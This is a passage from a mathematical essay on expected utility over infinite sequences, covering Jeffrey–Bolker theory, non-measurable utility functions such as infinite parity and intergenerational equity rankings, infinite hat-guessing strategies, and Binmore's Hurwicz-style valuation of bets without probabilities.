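Both definitions so far start with the utility of each complete sequence. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey and the mathematician Ethan Bolker worked out a theory in which events have utilities and single sequences need none. Broome (1990), in *Bolker-Jeffrey Expected Utility Theory and Axiomatic Utilitarianism*, explains it with the event "I have a refreshing swim with friends", whose value depends on how likely a cramp is and how bad a cramp would be. If A and B are disjoint events of positive probability, their values must satisfy the averaging rule

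U(A or B) = (P(A)U(A) + P(B)U(B)) / P(A or B).

The value of an event is thus its conditional expected utility. Any integrable utility function u gives values that obey the rule if we take the value of an event A to be the average of u over A, E(u | A). Bolker (1998), in *The Logic of Decision*, gives this as the standard example of an ordering that averages. Samet and Schmeidler (2019), in *Desirability relations in Savage's model of decision making*, find such values within Savage's theory. They hold one act fixed, so that each state also describes a consequence, and represent the desirability of an event by its conditional expected utility.

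Bolker proved a result in the other direction. He started from preferences between events and required, among other things, that "A or B" rank between A and B whenever one is better than the other. If the preferences meet his conditions, then U(A) = V(A)/P(A) represents them for some probability measure P and signed measure V. A signed measure adds up like a measure but may be negative, and V(A) is the event's value multiplied by its probability. The averaging rule follows because V and P both add over disjoint events.

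Bolker assumes that every event splits into smaller ones, so no event is a single fully described world. He also assumes that the collection of events is complete, meaning it contains the disjunction of any set of disjoint events, however many. The preference ordering excludes events of probability zero, because adding a null event B to A would leave the value at U(A), while the preference condition would require it to move towards U(B). Under the fair-coin measure each individual sequence is null, so the theory assigns it no value.

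Savage's theory requires an agent to have more preferences than the Jeffrey–Bolker theory does. *Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory*, an essay in favour of the Jeffrey–Bolker theory, objects that Savage's agent has to rank every function from states to consequences, including an act that leads to nuclear war if it rains and to an alien attack if it doesn't. A Jeffrey–Bolker agent ranks only events that it thinks possible. "I choose this action" can be one of these events, and it has a probability like any other.

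This last feature can change which action has the higher value. Broome considers a prisoner's dilemma against a twin who thinks as you do. You each get 5 if both are nice and 1 if both are nasty. If only one of you is nasty, that one gets 7 and the other gets 0. Suppose that, whatever you choose, your twin makes the same choice with probability 0.9. Then "I act nice" has value 0.9 × 5 = 4.5, and "I act nasty" has value 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 7 = 1.6. If we instead treat the twin's choice as a state in Savage's sense, its probability doesn't depend on your act. If the twin is nice with probability q, acting nasty has value 1 + 6q and acting nice has value 5q, so acting nasty has the higher value for every q. Broome keeps the Jeffrey–Bolker theory as a theory of which events are good news, but doesn't take it literally as a theory of decision. *Subjective Naturalism* treats the theory as a framework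 in which one can also use a causal rule for choosing actions.

### Demski's argument from computability

Abram Demski's *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions* (2020) recommends assigning values to events for a different reason. It argues against the view that a rational agent has a computable utility function defined on complete physical descriptions of the world. If such a description is an infinite string of bits, a computable utility function must be continuous, which rules out some preferences that are easy to state. In the paper's example, you get 10 if you press a button on any day and −10 if you never press it, and a 1 in the sequence marks the day you press it. An algorithm can output 10 once it finds the 1, but on the all-zero sequence it would search forever and never output −10.

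In Demski's proposal, the agent needs to value only events, not complete sequences, and it updates those values as the days pass. Suppose it initially assigns probability 2⁻⁽ᵗ⁺¹⁾ to pressing the button on day t and 1/2 to never pressing it. After n days without a press, the probability that it will ever press is 1/(2ⁿ + 1). The value of its situation is 0 at the start, −3.33 after one day and about −9.98 after ten. These values are easy to calculate even though the utility function is not computable. Demski adds that such an agent would press the button immediately.

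Expected utility can still be defined as an integral in the button example. The utility function is measurable and takes only two values, so it has an expectation under every measure, and its conditional expectations are the numbers that Demski's agent uses. Demski notes in passing that an agent could also evaluate events in the ordinary framework. The example therefore gives a reason to compute with conditional expectations, but it doesn't show that there is no underlying utility function.

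The conditional expectations are not always computable either. According to a review appended to Demski's post, they probably aren't often computable when the utility function itself is uncomputable. Suppose someone picks a computer program at random on the first day, and the button goes down on day n if the program halts after exactly n steps. An algorithm can calculate the probability of every finite string of days. But the probability that the button ever goes down is the probability that a random program halts. No algorithm can calculate that to arbitrary accuracy, so the value of the starting position is also uncomputable.

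### Double or nothing

If we start with values for events, do they always come from a utility function on sequences? Suppose a gambler starts with a fortune of 1 and bets all of it on 1 at every toss of a fair coin. Each 1 doubles the fortune, and the first 0 reduces it to 0. Let the value of a finite string be the gambler's fortune after it, so that the cylinder of n ones has value 2ⁿ and every other cylinder of length n has value 0.

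These values obey the averaging rule. The cylinder of n ones splits into two equally likely halves with values 2ⁿ⁺¹ and 0, whose average is 2ⁿ. Every other cylinder of length n has value 0, and so do both its halves. We can extend the values to all finite unions of cylinders by giving a union A the value 1/P(A) if it contains the sequence of all ones and 0 if it doesn't, so the whole space has value 1.

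If we take the utility of a single sequence to be the limit of the values of its prefixes, every sequence containing a 0 has utility 0. The only other sequence is all ones, which has probability zero. The limit is therefore 0 almost surely, and its integral is 0, although the value of the whole space is 1.

No other integrable utility function u makes E(u | A) equal the value of A for every cylinder A. Suppose one did. The cylinder [0] and all cylinders inside it have value 0, so u integrates to 0 over each of them. By the uniqueness argument for measures, u then integrates to 0 over every Borel subset of [0], including the subsets where u is positive and where it is negative, so u is 0 almost surely on [0]. The same holds on [10], [110], [1110] and so on. Together these cylinders cover everything except the all-ones sequence, so u would be 0 almost surely.

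Bolker's theorem doesn't apply to this example, because finite unions of cylinders are not a complete collection of events. In a complete collection, V has to add over countably many disjoint events. The cylinders [0], [10], [110], … each have value 0 and together have probability 1, so the whole space would have to have value 0 too. This constraint doesn't apply to an agent that values only events it can check after finitely many tosses. Its values are correct for a gambler who will stop after some fixed number of tosses, but wrong for one who never stops, since that gambler will almost surely lose everything.

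One odd way to keep the preferences is to change the probabilities as well as the utilities. The Jeffrey–Bolker theory allows this because preferences don't fix the probabilities uniquely. Broome notes that utilities bounded on one side can always be made bounded on both by a suitable change of both scales. Here we can replace P by the average of P and V, and each value U by 2U/(U + 1), which preserves the order of the events. The cylinder of n ones now has probability 1/2 + 2⁻⁽ⁿ⁺¹⁾ and a value just under 2. The new values come from a utility function that is 2 on the all-ones sequence and 0 elsewhere. But the all-ones sequence now has probability 1/2, so the agent no longer believes that the coin is fair.

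The problem can't arise if the values are bounded and the probabilities stay fixed. Suppose that every cylinder has a value between −M and M, and let Uₙ(ω) be the value of the cylinder given by the first n bits of ω. The averaging rule makes these values a martingale, meaning that the expected next value equals the present one. By a theorem of Joseph Doob, a bounded martingale almost surely converges to a limit, here called u(ω). For large n, Uₙ differs from u by more than ε only with a small probability δ, and then by at most 2M. Replacing u with Uₙ therefore changes any expectation by at most ε + 2Mδ, which tends to zero. Once n reaches a cylinder's length, the average of Uₙ over that cylinder equals the cylinder's value, so the average of u does too. In the double-or-nothing game, Uₙ differs from its limit with probability 2⁻ⁿ, but the difference is then 2ⁿ, so the expected error is 1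 for every n.

Bounded values are sufficient for an integrable utility function to exist, but not necessary. For example, T is integrable even though its expected value after n zeros is n + 2, which grows without limit. The product of this value and the probability of n zeros is (n + 2)/2ⁿ, which tends to zero. In general, values on finite unions of cylinders come from an integrable utility function exactly when the value of an event times its probability is close to zero for every event of sufficiently small probability.

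## Which utility functions have no expected value because they are not measurable?

A measurable utility function with values between 0 and 1 has an expected value under every probability measure. Non-measurable functions are hard to construct, but they include natural extensions of ordinary ideas, such as the distinction between odd and even, or equal concern for every generation.

### An infinite parity function

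Suppose a game pays 1 if a string of n coin tosses contains an odd number of ones, and 0 otherwise. Flipping any single bit switches the payoff. An infinite parity function p assigns 0 or 1 to every infinite binary sequence so that flipping any single bit likewise changes the value. We can't define p by counting the ones, because there may be infinitely many of them.

*Choice and the Hat Game* (Geschke, Lubarsky and Rahn, 2015) gives three constructions. One of them puts two sequences in the same class if they differ in only finitely many positions, and picks a representative from each class. Let p(ω) be 1 if ω differs from its representative in an odd number of positions, and 0 otherwise. Flipping one bit of ω keeps it in the same class and changes the number of differences by one, so p(ω) switches between 0 and 1. If the all-zero sequence represents its own class, then p agrees with ordinary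 parity on every sequence with finitely many ones. The construction uses the axiom of choice because there are uncountably many classes and no known rule for picking a representative from each.

To show that p is not measurable under the fair-coin measure P, let A be the set where p = 1 and suppose that A has a probability. Take any string x of length n. Flipping bit n + 1 maps the cylinder [x] onto itself and preserves all probabilities. It also swaps the members of A in [x] with the non-members, so

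P(A ∩ [x]) = P([x])/2.

For the empty string, this gives P(A) = 1/2, so A is independent of every cylinder. As in the proof of the zero-one law, A is then independent of itself, so its probability is 0 or 1. This contradicts P(A) = 1/2.

Geschke and colleagues finish instead with the Lebesgue density theorem, by which any set of positive probability fills more than 3/4 of some cylinder. Their method also gives the inner and outer measure of A. Suppose a Borel set B inside A had positive probability, and let [x] be a cylinder that B fills to more than 3/4. Flipping the next bit after x turns this part of B into a set outside A that also fills more than 3/4 of [x]. This is impossible because the two sets are disjoint, so A has inner measure 0. The same holds for its complement, so A has outer measure 1. The best bounds on the expected value of p that we can get from measurable functions below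 and above it are therefore 0 and 1.

The argument also works for a coin with any bias strictly between 0 and 1, if we replace 3/4 with a share close enough to 1. This is because flipping one bit multiplies probabilities by a bounded factor.

### A verdict on the long run

Suppose an agent wants to classify every infinite record as good or bad. It cares only about the long run, so changing finitely many bits must not change the verdict. It also treats ones and zeros as opposites, so flipping every bit must reverse the verdict.

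Suppose infinite binary records are classified as good or bad so that flipping every bit of a record always reverses its classification, while changing finitely many bits never does. This classification is not measurable under the fair-coin measure. To see why, let E be the set of good records and suppose that E has a probability. Flipping every bit preserves probabilities and swaps E with its complement, so P(E) = 1/2. But E is unaffected by finitely many changes, so P(E) must be 0 or 1 by the zero-one law, which is a contradiction.

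Blackwell and Diaconis (1996), in *A Non-Measurable Tail Set*, construct a classification of this kind from a free ultrafilter, which divides all sets of positions into large and small ones. Any set that contains a large set is large, and so is the intersection of two large sets. Exactly one of a set and its complement is large, and every finite set is small. A record is good if its ones occupy a large set of positions.

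Here too, both E and its complement have inner measure 0. If E contained a Borel set B of positive probability, consider the set of all sequences that differ from a member of B in only finitely many bits. This set is Borel because there are only countably many ways to change finitely many bits. It is also a tail event of positive probability, so its probability is 1. It lies inside E, so E would have probability 1 too.

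The rule that a record is good if its long-run frequency of ones is above 1/2, and bad if it is below, is measurable. But it doesn't classify records whose frequency is exactly 1/2, and a fair coin almost surely produces such a record. The non-measurability comes from requiring the rule to classify these records too.

We can also assign a long-run frequency to sequences whose fraction of ones has no limit, by choosing a finitely additive probability on positions that agrees with the limiting frequency whenever there is one. For example, if a sequence has ones at the positions whose first digit is 1 (1, 10 to 19, 100 to 199 and so on), its fraction of ones keeps swinging between about 1/9 and 5/9. Blackwell and Diaconis point out that the frequency we assign to this sequence can be any number in that range, depending on which finitely additive probability we chose. They say the method gives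 "the illusion of a concrete useful construction with little content".

Such a generalised frequency is measurable under the fair-coin measure because it almost surely equals 1/2. It may not be measurable under other measures, but Blackwell and Diaconis cite a proof that, if the continuum hypothesis holds, some generalised frequencies are measurable under every probability measure. So a utility function can depend on the axiom of choice and still have an expected value.

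### Equal treatment of infinitely many generations

Economists arrive at non-measurable preferences by starting from ethical principles. Let the nth bit be 1 if generation n lives well and 0 if it lives badly, and call the resulting infinite sequence a utility stream. Anonymity requires that swapping the fortunes of two generations, and therefore rearranging those of any finite number, leave a stream exactly as good as before. The strong Pareto principle requires that one stream be better than another if no generation is worse off in it and at least one is better off. The discounted sum f violates anonymity because it gives more weight to earlier generations. The long-run frequency violates strong Pareto because it ignores improvements to finitely many generations.

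Basu and Mitra (2003) proved in *Aggregating Infinite Utility Streams with InterGenerational Equity* that no real-valued function satisfies both principles. To see why, list the rational numbers between 0 and 1 as r₁, r₂, r₃, …. For each real number t between 0 and 1, let x(t) be the stream in which generation n lives well exactly when rₙ < t. Let y(t) be the same stream with one more generation living well. If a function u satisfies both principles, then u(x(t)) < u(y(t)).

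Now let s < t. Every generation that lives well in x(s) also lives well in x(t), and so do infinitely many others. By anonymity, we can give the extra good life in y(s) to one of these others without changing the value. The stream x(t) is better than the result, so u(y(s)) < u(x(t)). The intervals from u(x(t)) to u(y(t)) therefore don't overlap for different t. Each interval must contain a different rational number, which is impossible because there are uncountably many intervals and only countably many rationals.

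If we require a higher value only when finitely many generations gain, real-valued functions do exist. Using the class representatives from before, let D(ω) be the number of positions where ω has a 1 and its representative has a 0, minus the number where ω has a 0 and its representative has a 1. Each additional 1 raises D by one, and swapping two bits leaves D unchanged. D is odd exactly when p = 1, so D can't be measurable. (D/(1 + |D|) is a bounded function with the same ordering.)

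No anonymous function u that rises whenever a single 0 becomes a 1 is measurable under the fair-coin measure. By the Hewitt–Savage zero-one law, if the bits are independent and have the same bias, then any event unaffected by rearranging finitely many bits has probability 0 or 1. If u were measurable, this would apply to the event "u exceeds t" for every t, so u would almost surely equal some constant c. Flipping the first bit preserves the fair-coin measure, so u would almost surely equal c both before and after the flip, which is impossible because the flip always changes the value of u.

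### Zame's theorem and its correction

An agent that accepts both anonymity and strong Pareto has no utility function to integrate, but Lars-Gunnar Svensson proved in 1980 that it could still have a complete and transitive ranking of all streams. Zame (2007), in *Can intergenerational equity be operationalized?*, proved that no such ranking is measurable. So if we draw two streams x and y independently with fair coins, the event "y is at least as good as x" has no probability.

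Suppose a utility function that satisfies strong Pareto and is unchanged by rearranging finitely many bits had an expected value. Then the events "y is better than x" and "x is better than y" would have probabilities, which would be equal by symmetry. For a fixed x, rearranging finitely many bits of y doesn't affect whether y is better, so by the Hewitt–Savage law the probability that y is better than x is 0 or 1. Rearranging finitely many bits of x doesn't change whether that probability is 0 or 1, so by the same law "y is better than x" has probability 0 or 1 when both streams are random. It can't be 1, since "x is better than y" would then have probability 1 too. So almost all pairs would be tied, and we could fix a stream z such that almost every stream is exactly as good as z. By strong Pareto, flipping the first bit of each stream in this tied set makes it better or worse than z, so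 the flipped set doesn't overlap the original one. But both sets would have probability 1, which is impossible if they don't overlap.

Zame also made a stronger claim in his Theorem 1, and in Theorem 1′ for streams of zeros and ones. He claimed that for any strict preference that respects anonymity, measurable or not, the pairs it doesn't strictly rank have outer measure 1. Greinecker and Nielsen (2025) showed in *Strict Comparisons of Infinite Utility Streams* that this is false.

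Zame proved that the set of pairs (x, y) where x is better than y has inner measure 0, and so does the set where y is better. He concluded that their union also has inner measure 0, but this does not follow, because two sets of inner measure 0 can have a union of inner measure 1, as the parity set A and its complement do.

Greinecker and Nielsen's counterexample is a ranking with almost no ties. They group streams that are finite rearrangements of each other and put one group above another if some stream in it is at least as good for every generation as some stream in the other. This is a partial order because two different groups can't each be above the other. If x is at least as good everywhere as a finite rearrangement of y, and y as a finite rearrangement of x, then x is at least as good everywhere as a finite rearrangement of itself. This is only possible if the two are equal, so x and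 y belong to the same group. We can extend any partial order to one that ranks every pair by a theorem of Edward Szpilrajn, which uses a form of the axiom of choice. The resulting ranking satisfies anonymity and strong Pareto, and two streams tie only if one is a finite rearrangement of the other. Each stream has only countably many finite rearrangements, so two random streams tie with probability zero.

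Zame's other results remain correct, although he used Theorems 1 and 1′ to prove them. In those proofs he assumes, for contradiction, that the ranking is measurable. The two sets of strictly ranked pairs then have probabilities, which add up to the probability of their union. Greinecker and Nielsen's correction to *Can intergenerational equity be operationalized?* adds that in their example the set of ties is measurable, while the set where x is better has inner measure 0 and outer measure 1.

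### Which other principles cause the problem?

Luc Lauwers confirmed in a different way that these rankings aren't constructive. He proved in 2010 that any complete ranking satisfying anonymity and strong Pareto gives rise to a non-Ramsey collection of infinite sets of positive integers. A collection is Ramsey if some infinite set of positive integers has either all or none of its infinite subsets in the collection. Fred Galvin and Karel Prikry proved that every Borel collection is Ramsey, so a non-Ramsey collection is as hard to describe explicitly as a non-measurable set. *Social Welfare Relations and Irregular Sets* (Dubey and Laguzzi, 2020) describes a model of set theory that contains non-measurable sets and non-Ramsey collections but no ranking of this kind, so the rankings need more of the axiom of choice than non-measurable sets or non-Ramsey collections do.

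An explicit formula can be possible under weak Pareto, a weaker form of the Pareto principle that applies only if every generation gains. When the possible utility levels are 0, 1, 2, 3, …, Dubey and Laguzzi (2020) note in *Paretian Social Welfare Relations and Baire Property* that ranking streams by their lowest level satisfies both weak Pareto and anonymity. This formula fails if the levels include all the negative integers, since a stream may then have no lowest level. According to *A Social Welfare Function Satisfying Anonymity and Almost Weak Pareto* (2026), any suitable ranking in that case again implies that a non-Ramsey collection exists.

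Another version of the Pareto condition requires the function to increase when nobody loses and the generations that gain have long-run frequency 1. *On social welfare orders satisfying anonymity and asymptotic density-one Pareto* (2020) proves that an anonymous real-valued function can satisfy this condition if and only if each generation has finitely many possible utility levels. When the levels are 0 and 1, the lower limit of the fraction of ones satisfies both conditions. This function is measurable, but it does not change when only finitely many generations gain or lose.

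Suppose two streams differ only in the utilities of two generations, one of which is poorer than the other in both streams. Under strong equity, the better stream is the one in which the poorer generation has more and the richer one has less, even if the richer one loses much more than the poorer one gains. Dubey and Laguzzi (2026) prove in *On the construction and representation of social welfare orders satisfying consequentialist equity axioms* that a real-valued function can satisfy strong equity exactly when the set of possible utility levels is countable.

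For seven levels, a to g in increasing order, they give an explicit function. Generation n contributes 5⁻ⁿ at level a or g, 3⁻ⁿ at b or f, and 2⁻ⁿ at c, d or e. If the first generation moves from a to b and the second from g to f, their combined contribution rises from 0.24 to about 0.44. The function is continuous, so it has an expected value under every measure. If each generation's level is independent and all seven are equally likely, the expected value is

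2/7 × 1/4 + 2/7 × 1/2 + 3/7 × 1 = 9/14.

It isn't an attractive measure of welfare, since it falls when one generation moves from e to g and nobody else is affected. With eight or more levels, if any function satisfies strong equity, then a non-Ramsey collection exists, so no Borel function can satisfy strong equity.

An explicit ranking can also lack a utility function. For finitely many levels, Dubey and Laguzzi describe a ranking that satisfies strong equity and strong Pareto. It first compares which generations are at the lowest level in each stream. The earliest generation that is at that level in only one of the two streams decides the ranking. If there is no such generation, the comparison moves to the next level up. This rule is Borel, so "y is better than x" always has a probability, but no real-valued function represents the ranking if there are more than three levels. The ranking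 isn't anonymous, because it gives priority to earlier generations.

### What depends on the axiom of choice?

All the non-measurable examples so far rely on the axiom of choice, which allows infinitely many arbitrary selections at once, such as one representative from every class. The weaker axiom of dependent choice allows a sequence of selections, each depending on the ones before. It is enough for nearly all of ordinary analysis and probability theory.

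In 1970 Robert Solovay constructed a model of set theory in which dependent choice holds and every set of real numbers is Lebesgue measurable. His construction assumes that a standard axiom about very large infinite sets is consistent. Reading the bits of a sequence as the binary digits of a real number extends the result to Cantor space, so every set of sequences in the model has a fair-coin probability. The model therefore contains no infinite parity function, no free ultrafilter and no complete ranking of streams that satisfies anonymity and strong Pareto. It follows that one cannot prove that any of these exists from the ordinary axioms and dependent choice alone.

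Giving up the full axiom of choice would remove the problem, but it has strange consequences. Eldredge (2025), in *A probabilistic look at the infinite hat-guessing game*, mentions one. The real numbers can be divided into classes, with two numbers in the same class if their difference is rational. If every set of reals is measurable, there are strictly more classes than real numbers, even though every class contains infinitely many numbers.

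Solovay constructed another model, in which the full axiom of choice holds but every definable set of reals is measurable. The definition can be any formula of set theory, and it can refer to a particular real number and to ordinals. Zame concludes that nobody can define a ranking of streams and prove from the usual axioms that it satisfies both principles. Likewise, nobody can define a utility function and prove from those axioms that it is non-measurable under the fair-coin measure. A function that someone defines might still be non-measurable, since in some other models certain definable sets have no probability.

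A large class of utility functions is known to be measurable. If an algorithm can calculate u to any accuracy from long enough prefixes, u is continuous and therefore measurable. u is also measurable if an algorithm's estimates converge to u as it reads more bits, even without a known bound on the error. Each estimate depends on finitely many bits, so it is measurable, and limits of measurable functions are measurable. The same is true of limits of such limits. More generally, u is measurable if a formula expresses "u exceeds t" using conditions on individual bits and the phrases "for every n" and "there is an n", where n is a whole number, because any such formula defines a Borel set. The discounted sum, the long-run frequency, T and Demski's button all belong to this class.

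An artificial agent's utility function is therefore measurable if it is a computer program. A theory of rational preference that starts from every conceivable function or ranking must either exclude the non-measurable ones or adopt a decision rule for outcomes without probabilities.

### Guessing hats

The infinite hat game shows how much a non-measurable strategy can appear to achieve. Each of infinitely many players, numbered 1, 2, 3, …, receives a black or white hat by a fair coin toss. The players see every hat except their own, and then all guess its colour at the same time. They can agree on a strategy beforehand but can't communicate once they have their hats.

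With n players, each player is right with probability 1/2 under any strategy, because the other hats carry no information about their own, so the expected share of correct guesses is 1/2. The players can only influence how often they are right at the same time. If each guesses the colour that would make the total number of white hats even, they are all right with probability 1/2 and all wrong otherwise. If they form pairs in which one member guesses the colour of the partner's hat and the other guesses the opposite of the partner's colour, exactly half are right every time.

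With infinitely many players, the axiom of choice gives a strategy that Eldredge attributes to Yuval Gabay and Michael O'Connor. The players agree on a representative for each of the classes used to construct p. Each player sees every hat but their own, which is enough to identify the class, and guesses the colour that the representative has at their position. The actual sequence differs from the representative in only finitely many places, so all but finitely many players are right for every outcome of the coin flips. In another strategy, due to Hendrik Lenstra, each player guesses the colour that would make the infinite parity function p equal to 0, so either everyone is right or everyone is wrong.

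Under Gabay and O'Connor's strategy, the event "player i is right" has no probability for infinitely many players i. Changing player i's hat turns a correct guess into a wrong one, because the guess doesn't depend on that hat. So if the event has a probability, it must be 1/2. If this were true for every player, the expected share of correct guesses among the first n players would be 1/2 for every n. But this share tends to 1 on every sequence, so its expectation would have to tend to 1. The event therefore has no probability for at least one player, and the same argument works after leaving out any finite number of players, so there must be infinitely many such players.

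Let L and U be the lower and upper limits, as n grows, of the share of the first n players who are right. Eldredge proves that L ≤ 1/2 ≤ U almost surely under any measurable strategy. To prove the first inequality, suppose we know the first m hats. Each player beyond the mth is still right with probability 1/2, since that player's own hat is equally likely to be either colour. For k > m, the expected share of correct guesses among the first k players is therefore at most m/k + 1/2, even if the first m players are all right. Letting k grow shows that the expected value of L given the first m hats is at most 1/2. As m grows, this conditional expectation converges almost surely to L, by the martingale theorem used earlier for bounded values, so L ≤ 1/2 almost surely. Exchanging right and wrong gives the result for U.

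Even with a measurable strategy, the running share of correct guesses can fail to converge. Suppose the players form consecutive blocks, the kth ending at player k!, and each block plays the even-total strategy on its own. Almost surely, infinitely many blocks are entirely right and infinitely many are entirely wrong. Each block is much larger than all the earlier ones combined, so the running share keeps returning close to 1 and close to 0. Eldredge also constructs strategies with L = 1/2 and U equal to any chosen number from 1/2 to 1.

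These strategies are acts in Savage's sense. The state is the sequence of hats, and the consequence is the record of which players are right. Let the utility of a record be 1 if L is above 1/2, and 0 otherwise. Every measurable strategy then has expected utility 0, while Gabay and O'Connor's strategy gives utility 1 in every state, so Savage's integral for it is 1. But infinitely many bits of its record have no probability of being 1, so the strategy induces no probability measure on records and has no expected utility under the definition that uses measures on outcomes.

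It is hard to see how anyone could carry out such a strategy. Eldredge imagines players who hire a distant consultant to work one out for them. If the strategy consists of Borel functions, the consultant can use a standard code to send it as a single infinite sequence of bits. Borel functions are measurable, though, so the players would do no better than the theorem allows. The code can't transmit Gabay and O'Connor's strategy, because that strategy doesn't consist of Borel functions.

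### Countably many hypotheses

Whether a utility function is measurable also depends on the agent's beliefs. Suppose an agent considers countably many deterministic hypotheses, each predicting a single infinite sequence. For example, every hypothesis might be a computer program that prints one. If hypothesis i has prior probability wᵢ and predicts the sequence ωᵢ, then all the probability lies on a countable set C. Every utility function is measurable under this prior. The part of the set "u exceeds t" that lies inside C is countable and hence Borel, and the part outside C is a subset of a null set. If u is bounded, its expected value is simply

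E(u) = w₁u(ω₁) + w₂u(ω₂) + w₃u(ω₃) + …

with u an infinite parity function or anything else. For these sequences we don't even need the axiom of choice to define parity. We can list all the programs and, in each class that contains a predicted sequence, take as representative the one whose program comes first.

Some random processes also concentrate on a countable set. Consider again the coin whose nth toss is a 1 with probability 1/(n + 1)². It almost surely produces only finitely many ones, and there are only countably many sequences like that. If the all-zero sequence represents its class, the expected value of p is the probability of an odd number of ones,

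(1 − (1 − 2/4)(1 − 2/9)(1 − 2/16) …)/2 ≈ 0.39.

The factors come from averaging a quantity that is 1 when the number of ones is even and −1 when it is odd. The nth toss multiplies this average by 1 − 2/(n + 1)².

The problem returns whenever the agent gives positive probability to a hypothesis that spreads its probability over uncountably many sequences, as ordinary coin tossing does. Suppose the agent gives probability 0.99 to the all-zero sequence, where p is 0, and 0.01 to a fair coin. The all-zero sequence contributes nothing to the expected value of p, but the fair coin's contribution could be anything from 0 to 0.01. Even if every hypothesis about the environment is deterministic, the agent can cause the same problem by tossing coins to choose its actions, if its utility depends on the parity of those actions.

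## How can one decide about outcome sets that have no probability?

Suppose a bet pays 1 unit of utility if the infinite parity function p equals 1 on a sequence of fair coin tosses, and 0 otherwise. The winning set A has inner measure 0 and outer measure 1, so the bet has no expected utility. An agent may still have to choose between this bet and a guaranteed 0.3 units.

### Refusing the bet

The simplest policy is to leave bets on sets without a probability out of decision theory. Goodsell and Nebel, in *Symmetry, Invariance, and Imprecise Probability*, call this the hardline orthodox view and cite the philosopher Bas van Fraassen, who found it unacceptable to require probabilities everywhere.

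This policy prevents some easy comparisons. A second bet might pay 1 if p = 1 and 0.5 otherwise. It would never pay less than the first bet and would sometimes pay more, but neither bet has an expected utility. Goodsell and Nebel object that any set, measurable or not, is surely at least as likely as each of its subsets. They add that meteorologists treat rain as at least as likely as heavy rain without first checking that both events are measurable.

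One defence of the policy is that nobody could settle the parity bet. No finite number of tosses determines p, and even the whole sequence determines it only given a choice of representatives that nobody can write down. Norton (2019), in *Uncountable Problems*, replies that this may only show how weak our descriptions are. Most real numbers have no description either, because there are only countably many sentences. Norton's reply is a good reason for a theory of inference to cover non-measurable sets, but a weaker reason for a theory of choice to do so, since an agent can decline any bet that nobody can settle.

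### Inner and outer expectations

We can bound the value of a non-measurable bet by comparing it with measurable ones. For a bounded utility function u, the inner expectation is the largest expected value of any measurable function that never exceeds u, and the outer expectation is the smallest expected value of any measurable function that is never below u. The largest value exists because we can take a sequence of measurable functions that never exceed u and whose expectations approach the least upper bound, and the pointwise supremum of that sequence is also measurable and never exceeds u.

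The parity bet has inner expectation 0 and outer expectation 1. Suppose a mixed bet pays 1 if the first two tosses are 11, pays 0 if they are 00, and otherwise pays 1 exactly when p = 1. Its inner expectation is 1/4 and its outer expectation is 3/4. An agent should therefore prefer it to a sure 0.2 and prefer a sure 0.8 to it, whatever the agent thinks about parity.

In *Non-measurability, imprecise credences, and imprecise chances*, Isaacs, Hájek and Hawthorne (2022) argue that an imprecise probability is much better than none. But the interval from 0 to 1 doesn't determine how the parity bet ranks against any sure amount strictly between 0 and 1, such as 0.3.

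Such wide intervals also cause trouble with learning. In *Does non-measurability favour imprecision?*, Dorr imagines a spinner with a lamp that lights when the pointer stops at a "blessed" point. On a boring spinner, the blessed points fill a third of the circle. On an interesting one, they have inner measure 0 and outer measure 1, like A. You get one of the two spinners by a fair coin toss, and its lamp lights on 10 of 30 spins. Dorr thinks you should become more confident that your spinner is the boring one, since 10 is the most likely count for that spinner.

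The boring spinner produces the exact record of 30 results with probability L = (1/3)¹⁰(2/3)²⁰, or about 5 × 10⁻⁹. For the interesting spinner, the record has inner measure 0 and outer measure 1, so its probability x could be anything from 0 to 1. The probability of the boring spinner was exactly 1/2 before the record, and by Bayes's rule it is now L/(L + x), which could be anything from about 5 × 10⁻⁹ to 1.

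One could reply by assuming that the interesting lamp lights independently on each spin, with an unknown probability q. The record then has probability q¹⁰(1 − q)²⁰, which is never greater than L, so the boring spinner's probability ends up between 1/2 and 1. But this assumes the blessed set has a probability, which its inner and outer measures don't imply.

### Binmore and the Hurwicz criterion

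*A minimal extension of Bayesian decision theory* (Binmore, 2015) considers an agent that has probabilities for some events and has just noticed others. In his example, a blind Martian in a casino has learned that the roulette number falls in 1–18 half the time and in 19–36 the other half. Then a player starts betting on odd and even. For the Martian, the event "odd and at most 18" has inner measure 0 and outer measure 1/2.

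Let π(E) be the value of a bet that pays 1 on the event E. Binmore assumes that π(E) is a smooth, increasing function v(x, y) of the inner measure x and the outer measure y. If the bet pays only when an independent coin of bias z also lands heads, both measures are multiplied by z, and so is the value:

v(zx, zy) = z·v(x, y).

Differentiating with respect to x shows that the slope of v in x is the same at (zx, zy) as at (x, y). As z tends to 0, this slope tends to the slope at (0, 0), so it is constant. The same is true for y. Since a sure win has value 1, it follows that

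π(E) = (1 − α) × inner measure + α × outer measure

for some α between 0 and 1. This is the Hurwicz criterion, named after the economist Leonid Hurwicz. It gives the parity bet the value α.

Binmore then argues that α must be 1/2. Suppose we toss two extra fair coins. If p = 0, you win when the first lands heads, and if p = 1, you win when the second does. Binmore assumes that this is as good as betting on one fair coin, since the coin that counts is always fair. You are certain to win if both land heads and certain to lose if both land tails, so the winning set has inner measure 1/4 and outer measure 3/4. Its value is 1/4 + α/2, which equals 1/2 only if α = 1/2. (Binmore's own calculation overlooks the certain win when both coins land heads, and for some biased coins it gives an outer measure above 1. The corrected bounds lead to the same α.)

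The resulting values don't add up like probabilities. Each roulette number has inner measure 0 and outer measure 1/2 for the Martian, and so has value 1/4, which gives a total of 9 for the 36 numbers. The same thing happens with coin tosses. The function D from the previous section rises by one whenever a 0 becomes a 1. Dividing D by 3 leaves a remainder of 0, 1 or 2. Each remainder defines a set with inner measure 0 and outer measure 1, and so does each pair of remainders. A bet on remainder 0 therefore has the same value, 1/2, as a bet that wins on either 0 or 1.

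Binmore accepts this, and describes the theory as a temporary expedient until the agent has learned enough to assign probabilities. The theory also rejects the principle that one may merge events with the same prize without changing a gamble's value. Binmore proves that this principle, along with the other postulates, would force π to be additive. Without it, suppose the remainders 0, 1 and 2 give prizes with utilities x, y and z. The value is then

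½xyz + ½(1 − (1 − x)(1 − y)(1 − z)).

For prizes of 0.9, 0.1 and 0.1, this is 0.464. Raising the second prize to 0.9 increases it to 0.536, so the second prize matters here, although it made no difference when the prizes were 0 and 1.

### Expected uncertain utility

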